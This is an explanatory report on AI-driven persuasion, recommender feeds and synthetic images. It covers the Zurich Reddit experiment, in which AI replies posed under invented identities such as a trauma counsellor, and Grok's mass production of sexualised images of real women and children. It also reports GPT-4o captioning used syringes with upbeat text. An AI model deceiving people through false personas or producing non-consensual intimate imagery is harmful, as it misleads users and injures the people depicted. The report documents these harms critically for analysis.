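A team from the University of Zurich used false accounts to test AI-written replies on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The accounts commented on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, language models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knock-out tournament, and a researcher checked the chosen reply before it was posted. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

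The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, and replies based on the post alone did so 17% of the time. The rate was 9% for a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments and about 3% for human commenters. The human figure includes every hurried reply, so it is a weak comparison for replies chosen as the best of 16 drafts. Still, the personalised replies also did better than 98% of the forum's experienced persuaders, who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

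Other weaknesses are harder to answer. The team dropped every post that was later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate is too high. The accounts also used invented identities, which, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some posters may have awarded deltas because of a false life story rather than an argument. Deltas are also public acknowledgements made in a forum devoted to changing one's mind, and the team did not check what posters believed a month later.

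The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised when they told users about it in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the lead researcher had received a warning. Reddit announced legal demands against the researchers, who scrapped the study.

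The experiment also offers evidence on whether the difficulty of distributing messages limits such campaigns. Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. (A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner.) The remaining 13 accounts were still a lot for a single forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments over about four months, and the team says no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. However, the team had an easier task than most propagandists, since everyone it replied to had asked for an argument.

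### How far a conversation can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports a much larger test with paid participants. In three experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults, those in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had been instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the team compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

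A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved participants' opinions by about 12 points, and Grok 3 moved them by 9. Conversing with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A model's persuasiveness depended mostly on how much information it supplied. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Knowledge of the person being persuaded added less than half a point on average, which is consistent with the very small difference between personalised and ordinary replies in the Zurich experiment. Neither experiment gives much support to the common fear that AI propaganda will work by fitting its message to each voter's psychology.

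A model with web search also checked 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 16 points, and almost 30% of the claims it produced were false. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more convincing. They seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

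Persuasion of this kind does not require a leading company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest equipment could run such a system without a company's safeguards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

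### Why the same effect may be small in daily life

Hackenburg and colleagues note that a paid survey provides people willing to discuss politics for several minutes, which is the hardest thing for a campaign to get. Their participants earned a fixed fee after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, so they were not just waiting to be paid. But they had signed up for a study, whereas most people who receive a political message from a stranger can ignore it.

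A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

average shift in the population = shift per conversation × share of people who have one × share of the shift that lasts

If a conversation with a model moves a voter by 10 points, 2% of voters have such a conversation, and 40% of the effect lasts a month, the average shift across all voters after a month is 0.08 points (the 2% is an assumption). An even smaller shift could decide a close election if only one campaign used the technique. But rival campaigns can use the same models, and some of their effects would then cancel out.

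A company with a popular chatbot has far less trouble getting people to have such a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Those chatbots are not normally instructed to change anyone's mind, so the survey results overstate the effect of an ordinary chat. But if a company did give that instruction, or training accidentally introduced a consistent slant, the chatbot would reach users without false accounts or a way past spam filters.

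## Harm through personalised recommendations

A recommender system largely determines how many people see a posted message, picture or video. A feed can be harmful even when no single item in it is. For example, seeing three hundred ordinary weight-loss videos in a week could be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder.

### How a recommender fills a feed

X has published more of its recommender than any other large social network. The description that X (2026) released with its code in May covers the "For You" feed, which users see by default. The process runs roughly as follows:

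1. **Collect candidates.** The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also searches everyone else's posts for likely matches, by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and comparing the lists.
2. **Filter.** It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from people the user has blocked.
3. **Predict reactions.** For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply, linger on it, block its author, report it, and so on.
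4. **Score.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.
5. **Show.** The highest-scoring posts go into the feed after a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.
6. **Record and update.** Whatever the user does next joins their history, which changes the next set of predictions. Companies also use such records to retrain the model.

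The score itself is a simple sum:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of Claude, lists the weights as of December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A like counts for 0.708 points, a reply between people who follow each other for 20, and a tap on "not interested" for −55.72. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested" tap for a post. The first adds 0.035 points and the second subtracts 0.056, which gives the post a score of about −0.02. A 1% chance of a reply between people who follow each other would add 0.2 points and raise the score to about 0.18.

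Mick's figures are one outsider's reading, but they illustrate how much depends on numbers that the company picks and can change at any time. By his account, the penalty for "not interested" was 43.2 points in August. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that Twitter's earlier formula also gave negative feedback a high weight. The company had already revised the published weights once by the time the essay appeared. None of the predicted actions measures whether a post is true or whether seeing it leaves the user better off.

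### How a mild preference takes over a feed

An invented example shows how the last step can feed back into the first. A topic fills 10% of a woman's feed. She clicks on 6% of the items about it and on 3% of everything else. The recommender then gives the topic a share of the next feed equal to its share of her clicks. If the current share is s, the next one is:

6s / (6s + 3(1 − s)) = 2s / (1 + s)

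| Round | Topic's share of the feed | Her overall click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 18% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 31% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 47% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 64% | 4.9% |

The user's tastes have not changed, and she still ignores 94% of the items on the topic. The topic takes up more of her feed because each increase gives her more chances to click, and the recommender counts those clicks as new evidence of interest. A company that watched only her click rate would conclude that the feed was improving.

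This example leaves out several things that limit the effect in real feeds. People get bored, so the 6% would probably fall. They can also tap "not interested" or search for something else. X limits repeated authors and removes posts the user has already seen, and many recommenders mix in unfamiliar items to test whether the user likes them.

The supply of suitable items also limits how much of the feed a topic can fill. If the woman sees 200 items a day, the topic needs 20 of them at the start and 128 by the fourth round. If people post only 40 suitable new items a day, the topic cannot exceed 20% of her feed unless the recommender uses poorer matches, which she is less likely to click on. A service that can generate items does not have this limit. It can make the other 88 and model them on the ones she clicked. A limit on the topic itself would still work, but a filter for posts she has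 already seen would not stop the generated items, because they are all new, and a limit on repeated authors would not help if they came from many accounts.

### Where generative models come in

Recommenders have traditionally selected items without writing anything. Companies are now adding generative models to them at several points, and *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong at most of these points. The researchers work at Pinterest, where people search for and save pictures. Their examples come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which are all now old models.

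A generative model can describe items and users. For instance, it can write a photo caption that other software uses to match the photo with people. It can also rewrite a search. When researchers asked Llama to expand on "activity suggestion in North Korea", one of its three suggestions was "outdoor adventures in DMZ border region". The DMZ is one of the most heavily fortified borders in the world. A model can also choose items directly, given only a short description of a person and a request for ten products. If few real products fit an unusual request, the model may invent some or ignore part of the request without telling the user.

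A generative model can produce the recommended items themselves, as in feeds of AI video. In a chat, it can also suggest the next question, often as a button beneath the answer. These suggestions could be harmful. For the search "food for tall women", GPT-4o proposed "best diets for maintaining healthy weight in tall women", although the search did not mention weight. If a user taps a button like that, the service records the question as the user's own, and later suggestions can build on an interest that the model introduced.

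### The Pinterest researchers' framework

Herlihy and colleagues compare a person's real attributes, such as age, sex or ethnicity, with those the system uses. The system may keep an attribute the user has revealed, infer one wrongly, or ignore one the user stated on purpose.

Wrong guesses are most likely with new users, because the service knows little about them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to recommend fashion products for "25, trader, Citadel" (Citadel is an investment firm) and for "30, recruiter, Google". Neither prompt gave the person's sex. GPT-4o recommended a men's watch, a dress shirt and other menswear for the trader, and a Tory Burch wallet and a lip stain for the recruiter. A female trader who joined such a service would start with a feed of men's clothes, and each click on the least bad option would seem to confirm that she was a man.

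A system can also rely too heavily on an attribute, even one it has guessed correctly. When asked for travel tips for "Ali", GPT-4o advised him to "verify" his documents and to tell his bank about the trip so that it would not freeze his accounts. It told "Michael" only to "organize" his documents and avoid "access issues". The researchers infer that the model made assumptions about Ali's visa and finances. They may be right, but with only one answer per name, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for their claim that GPT-4o guessed the politics of a 55-year-old male farmer from Oklahoma, because the ten autobiographies it recommended to him included those of Jane Fonda and Bruce Springsteen as well as Ronald Reagan's.

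Firmer evidence comes from a 2022 study by Shen and colleagues, summarised by Herlihy and colleagues, of a restaurant recommender built on a language model. The system recommended cheaper restaurants when given names associated with Black Americans, and was more likely to recommend casinos and dive bars when the input suggested the user was gay. The study predates ChatGPT, so its results may not hold for current models.

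Safeguards against stereotyping can lead a model to disregard personal details that are relevant to a request. The researchers told a model never to mention sensitive attributes such as age, then gave it the search "outfits for women 50+". It returned "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style" and "comfortable yet stylish footwear options", which ignore the age range the user had specified.

The framework's most original idea is "sanitization", in which a model describes something harmful in pleasant terms. Herlihy and colleagues showed GPT-4o a picture of used syringes among rubbish. It mentioned the syringes when they asked only for a caption, but when they also asked for a positive, uplifting tone where possible, it wrote "Join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet". A recommender that relied on this caption could show the picture to people interested in gardening or volunteering.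 A safety check that covered only the caption would miss the problem, and could miss a picture that promotes self-harm in the same way. Herlihy and colleagues recommend checking the caption together with the picture, screening out unsuitable pictures beforehand and keeping an older, non-generative system as a fallback.

They collected examples to show that these failures are possible, without measuring how often they occur, on Pinterest or anywhere else.

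### Ranking that favours AI-written text

Researchers have more carefully measured another bias, which favours AI-generated content in search results. Modern search systems often use neural retrievers, models that compare the meaning of a query with that of each document. Dai and colleagues found that these retrievers tend to rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, and named the effect "source bias". Researchers later found it in image and video searches. In *Generative Ghost* (2025), a model searching a mixed collection ranked AI-generated videos above real ones, and this bias grew as the researchers added more AI videos to its training data.

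AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, which means that a language model can predict it easily. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers favour AI-written text because they overrate predictable documents. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to the examples that developers train retrievers on. Passages marked as relevant in those datasets tend to differ from the rest in fluency and word choice, much as AI text differs from human text, so a retriever can learn to reward that style. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also attributes the preference to training. If that is right, developers can reduce it by changing the training, and *Relevance Supervision* reports two methods that did so. Older search methods that match keywords show no consistent preference, according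 to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

The bias could let someone copy a nurse's article about sleeping tablets, have a model rephrase it, and appear above her in the results. Any mistake the model introduced would rank higher too. An assistant with web search might then retrieve the faulty version and repeat it to users, some of whom would post the answer online. But most of these experiments compare passages with the same meaning in a test collection. A commercial feed also weighs who posted an item and how people reacted to it, which could outweigh a small advantage in style. Some companies also try to disfavour AI-written text. Mick's reading of X's code, for example, mentions an "llm slop" label for AI-written replies.

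### AI-video feeds and personalisation from chats

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. OpenAI released its Sora app, which had a similar feed, a few days later. In both, users wrote prompts to generate videos, which other people could watch and remake in their own versions. The recommender still chose among finished videos, so these feeds worked much like TikTok, except that the videos were much easier to make. Complaints about Sora at its launch were mostly about deepfakes and copyrighted characters rather than the effects of watching such a feed for hours.

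A service could go further and generate a video for one viewer because a model predicts that she will watch it. The feedback loop would then determine which videos are made as well as which ones she sees. No creator would have to want to make the video. Her feed would be as private as a chatbot conversation, but she would not have asked for anything in it.

Companies can also use chatbot conversations to personalise an ordinary feed. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and adverts on its apps. In the company's example, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose adverts, and it left the EU, the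 UK and South Korea out of the initial launch.

People tell chatbots outright that they are lonely or in debt, which a recommender would otherwise have to infer from their clicks. Meta's list of excluded subjects offers some protection, but only when software recognises those subjects. For example, a system that filed a health question about mixing wine with sleeping tablets under "wine" could respond with adverts for wine. The list did not include debt or loneliness, and an advertiser selling expensive loans would value knowing about either.

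### X's move to a Grok-based ranker

X has gone furthest in rebuilding its feed around AI. In October 2025 Elon Musk said the company aimed to delete all heuristics, or hand-written rules, within four to six weeks. Social Media Today quoted him as saying that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video". X later had Grok rank the "Following" feed as well, but kept a chronological option.

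The published code shows a smaller change than the announcement suggested. Its ranker borrows the design of Grok-1, an early language model, but it predicts the probability of likes and replies instead of generating text. X says it has removed "most heuristics", but some rules remain, such as the limit on repeated authors. Separate models sort posts by subject and check for spam and violations of X's policies.

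The change makes bias harder to find by reading the code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, says in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. He argues that any preference now sits inside the trained model, which favours populist and right-wing accounts because it has learned that anger attracts replies. This is a plausible prediction, but he did not test the new ranker. The release he was discussing, from January 2026, also appeared to lack the weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar complaints. In August X added the weights and let outsiders run parts of the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The change of ranker is also part of the EU's proceedings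 against X, according to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues that found a problem with the weights. In September and October 2024, before the move to Grok, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, but the "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that did not.

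Replies seem to explain much of the mismatch. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. Users who argued with a post they hated therefore got more posts like it. The effect was stronger for Democrats, and the researchers do not know why.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed with the diagnosis. He said angry replies had been the biggest cause of such posts, and that X had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported a similar change in July. Bier said the new weighting cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but if he is roughly right, a single weight had caused much of the problem. In October, Musk announced that the feed would rely less on likes,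 reposts and replies (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*).

Another remedy is to rank posts by what people say they value. Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order did not correlate with the ranking by engagement. Epstein's team built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes him as saying it is not a complete solution because it could produce feeds that only echo a person's tastes.

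### Do recommendations lead people to extreme material?

A common fear is that a recommender leads someone from mainstream videos to extreme ones in small steps and changes their beliefs. For this to happen, the recommender must show people material they would not have chosen, and that material must change what they believe.

There is fairly good evidence that ranking changes what people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users reported how they felt about their political allies and opponents after reading each post. Compared with posts in date order, posts picked by the engagement ranking left them warmer towards their own side and more hostile to the other. The direction of the effect varies between studies, though. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified posts from far-left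 friends by about 22% for far-left users, giving them more of what they agreed with, while Epstein's team found nearly the opposite on X. The audit had only 51 far-left participants, and Twitter had changed its owner and ranking weights between the two studies.

Evidence that users' own choices matter more than algorithms comes partly from automated accounts. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes Twitter bots that had no political preferences and differed only in whom they followed first. Those first accounts strongly affected what the bots later saw and shared. Bots that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right, while bots that started on the left drifted towards the centre. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have found little evidence that algorithms confine people to material that matches their views. In a large experiment during the 2020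 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no change in their political attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why such an experiment could miss a real effect. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. They analysed people who had previously used the ranked feed separately from those who had used the chronological one.

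Turning the algorithm on changed people's political attitudes, but turning it off had no detectable effect, as in the Meta experiment. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began following conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so turning it off did not undo its effect.

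This result weakens the contrast between recommendations and choice, because a recommender introduced people to some of the accounts they "choose" to follow. It gives less support to the fear about extremism. A conservative view of the Trump investigations is not extremism, and neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed. The effects were modest and came from the 24% of users who had been avoiding the default feed, who may differ from other users. The experiment also predates the Grok-based ranker.

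Violence is even harder to trace to a feed. After a fatal stabbing in Southport in 2024, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker spread on X, and rioters attacked mosques and refugee shelters in several British towns. Amnesty International (2025) assessed X's published code and concluded that the platform's design "played a central role" in spreading the falsehoods that fuelled the violence. Researchers can tell from code that a ranker rewards posts that provoke replies, whether or not they are true, but not how many rioters learned of the rumour from a recommendation rather than from a friend or a group chat.

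Gauthier and colleagues' result may be a reason to test recommenders on people who have not yet used them. These people are increasingly hard to find because the ranked feed is usually the first thing a new user sees.

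## Harm through synthetic images

A feed mostly affects the person scrolling through it. A synthetic image more often injures someone else, usually the person it shows.

### How a model makes or edits a picture

Most image generators learn by removing noise. During training, software takes a captioned photograph, mixes in random specks and has the model estimate what it added:

noisy picture = a × original picture + b × random noise

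A picture with a little noise mixed in looks slightly grainy, while one that is almost all noise is unrecognisable. A model trained on millions of pictures at every level of noise can start from noise alone. It estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until a picture emerges.

The user's description steers each step. Many systems estimate the noise twice, once with the description and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

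estimate used = estimate without description + g × (estimate with description − estimate without description)

If g is 1, the software uses the estimate made with the description. A higher value makes the picture follow the description more closely but usually makes the results less varied. Some generators instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

To edit a photograph, the model takes the picture and the instruction as input. Some tools keep most of the photograph and regenerate one area, such as a coat that the user wants in blue. Others redraw the whole picture, using the original as a guide so that the face, pose and background still match. The model fills in anything the photograph does not show with what is typical of similar pictures in its training data. "Undressing" is therefore a misleading name for what some of these tools do, because they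 cannot reveal what is under the clothes. They attach an invented body to a real face, so people who know the woman in the picture will still recognise her.

### How a fake injures someone

A man who uses a holiday photograph of a colleague to make a fake nude has used her likeness sexually without her agreement, even if he only keeps the image on his phone. If she finds out, she may no longer feel safe at work. If he posts it, other people see it, and she cannot know who has saved a copy. If he also convinces their employer that the picture is real, she may lose her job.

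A synthetic image can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it is real. A label saying "made with AI" can prevent a false belief, but it does little about the humiliation. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both real and fake pictures. The harms included isolation and ruptured relationships as well as immediate distress.

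### What happened on X

X has let users summon Grok in public threads since December 2024. In late December 2025 it added image editing. Anyone could reply to a post containing a photograph, mention Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. As Fontana and colleagues explain, someone making a sexual fake previously had to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all of this. The pictures probably fooled few people, since the request was usually visible in the thread, but the person pictured and her followers could see them.

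Most people who summoned Grok did so under someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, examined 50,000 mentions of Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Of the mentions that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster. That figure includes ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of all mentions were requests for an image. In one thread, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and other users then asked Grok for sexual versions, which it produced.

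Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", which the account said it was "urgently fixing". A model writes that account's posts, so this was weak evidence of what the company was doing. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January, Nikita Bier, then X's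 head of product, announced record engagement over the previous four days without mentioning the images.

X restricted the feature in two stages. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Futurism notes that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in pictures. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

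Many of the earlier pictures also stayed up. On 15 January, posts on X still displayed 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, had found in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that anyone with an image's direct web address could still open it after the post was gone. Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores, although they had removed similar "nudifying" apps made by other developers.

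### Three million, 1.8 million or 3%

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, which lead to the estimate as follows:

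12,995 sexualised images ÷ 20,000 sampled = 65%

65% × 4.6 million images ≈ 3 million

3 million ÷ (11 days × 1,440 minutes) ≈ 190 a minute

The published total of 3,002,712 is an estimate, and random sampling alone leaves an uncertainty of about 30,000 in either direction. The definition affects the total far more. The centre counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids, so a picture like the one Musk posted of himself would count. It did not look at the requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real women from pictures of people who do not exist. The estimate therefore does not show that Grok made three million non-consensual images.

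Conger and colleagues counted only sexual images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that such images made up at least 41% of the total, or at least 1.8 million images. Bouchaud found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. These counts suggest that the centre's 65% is not simply a software error, though the exact figure may be too high.

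In a study released in November 2026, Fontana and colleagues found that Grok supplied an intimate image of a real person at a user's explicit request in about 3% of the image-generating conversations they examined. They collected roughly two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. The researchers used a model to find conversations in which Grok had fulfilled such a request. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the image. Excluding these lowers the rate to 2.94%.

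| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Restrictions in force | Almost none | Almost none | Both the paywall and the ban on revealing edits |
| What counted | A sexualised picture of anyone, real or invented | A sexualised picture of a woman | A request for an intimate picture of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
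| Unit | Image | Image | Conversation |
| Images or conversations examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 50,041 |
| Result | 65% | At least 41% | About 3% |

The 65% and 3% figures in the table use different definitions, so the difference between them should not be read as a fall. Someone who asked for an image of an imaginary woman on a beach would count toward the 65% figure but not the 3% figure, regardless of the period. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. Separating the effect of the restrictions from that of the change in definition would require applying one definition to both periods.

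Their data do suggest that Grok was making far fewer public images of any kind. It generated an image in about 2.5% of the conversations they collected, whereas in late December at least a quarter of the mentions Bouchaud examined were requests for one. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts images generated and the second counts requests, but the difference is large.

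The 3% figure could be too high or too low. One person did the final review, to spare others from seeing the pictures, so that person's idea of what is intimate affects the result. The researchers also could not examine 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared. If X removed some of those pictures for being abusive, the true rate was higher. These counts all exclude private use of Grok.

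### What people asked for, and whom they targeted

Many of the confirmed requests in the study by Fontana and colleagues asked for changes to a picture in small steps. About 60% asked for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for the removal of clothes or more bare skin. Others asked for a different pose or transparent fabric. The categories overlap, and three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two of them. Someone designing a wedding dress might innocently ask for a shorter hem or a lower neckline. The same request can be abusive when it follows several others and the photograph shows a stranger. A filter that checks only the latest message, or only looks for nudity, will miss some abusive requests.

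Nearly 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and about 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The model classified 25% of the targets as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals, but these shares are unreliable because it chose the right category only 52% of the time in a test. Human annotators also found it hard to distinguish ordinary users from minor influencers. The most frequently named celebrities appeared in only 28 conversations each, so a safeguard limited to a list of famous faces would protect few of the targets.

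A small group of users made a large share of the images. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, of whom 170 made repeated requests and accounted for 56% of the conversations. The nine most active accounted for a fifth. Suspending those nine accounts early would have prevented about 300 cases with little effect on other users. But nearly 670 users appear only once. Together with the first offences of repeat users, their requests make up more than half of the cases, all of which a service that acts only after a first offence would still have allowed.

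### Images of child sexual abuse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample (0.5%), which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, random sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the finding, because 23,000 is not a minimum and the centre's definition, which includes swimwear, is much broader than most legal definitions of abuse material. Bouchaud, using a different model, found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A manual check of these identified 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

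*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Internet Watch Foundation analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore 2.8 times that of 2025. (The foundation's total of 8,029 for 2025 also includes videos.) Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reports that some of the children were under two.

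The number of images analysts find also depends on where they look and what people report, so production may not have risen by the same factor. The count leaves out images that stay on an offender's computer and does not show how many of the others came from large commercial services. Indicator reports that the foundation has linked Grok's app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, but offenders also use freely available models offline.

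A fake sexual image made from a real child's photograph can harm that child even if no adult ever touched them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* states that hundreds of people under 18 in the UK have reported nude or sexual pictures of themselves that they say someone faked or manipulated. These children may have to explain to parents and classmates that the pictures are not real. Wholly invented images have no such victim, but realistic ones can lead investigators to spend time searching for a child who does not exist. The EU's lawmakers also argue that they risk making sexual violence against children seem normal.

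### Political images that mislead

A sexual fake can injure someone without deceiving anyone, but a misleading picture of a politician mostly does its damage by convincing people. A rough way to think about its effect is:

people misled = people who see it × share who think it is real × share who did not already believe what it shows

If a million people see a faked photograph of a candidate taking a bribe, 20% think it is real, and 10% of those did not already consider the candidate corrupt, the photograph changes 20,000 people's minds about the candidate (all figures are illustrative). The 10% is low because fakes often circulate among people who already dislike the target. The damage also depends on timing. A fake that appears the evening before a vote leaves little time for a correction, while one that appears months earlier may be forgotten by polling day.

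The number of AI pictures of politicians is weak evidence of deception, because a picture of a president is not deceptive in itself and many such pictures are obvious jokes. Bouchaud found that 6% of Grok's images showed recognisable public figures. About a third of the more than 350 people identified were political figures, including Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and Keir Starmer. Bouchaud concludes that Grok had no apparent safeguards against content that people could use for propaganda or disinformation. The evidence of weak safeguards is stronger for extremist material, since Grok also produced Nazi imagery and propaganda for the terrorist group Islamic State.

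Politicians are also targets of sexual fakes, making up about 5% of the people targeted in the study by Fontana and colleagues. One image in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. Such a picture can demean her or discourage other women from standing for office even if nobody thinks it is real.

### Refusals, paywalls and geoblocking

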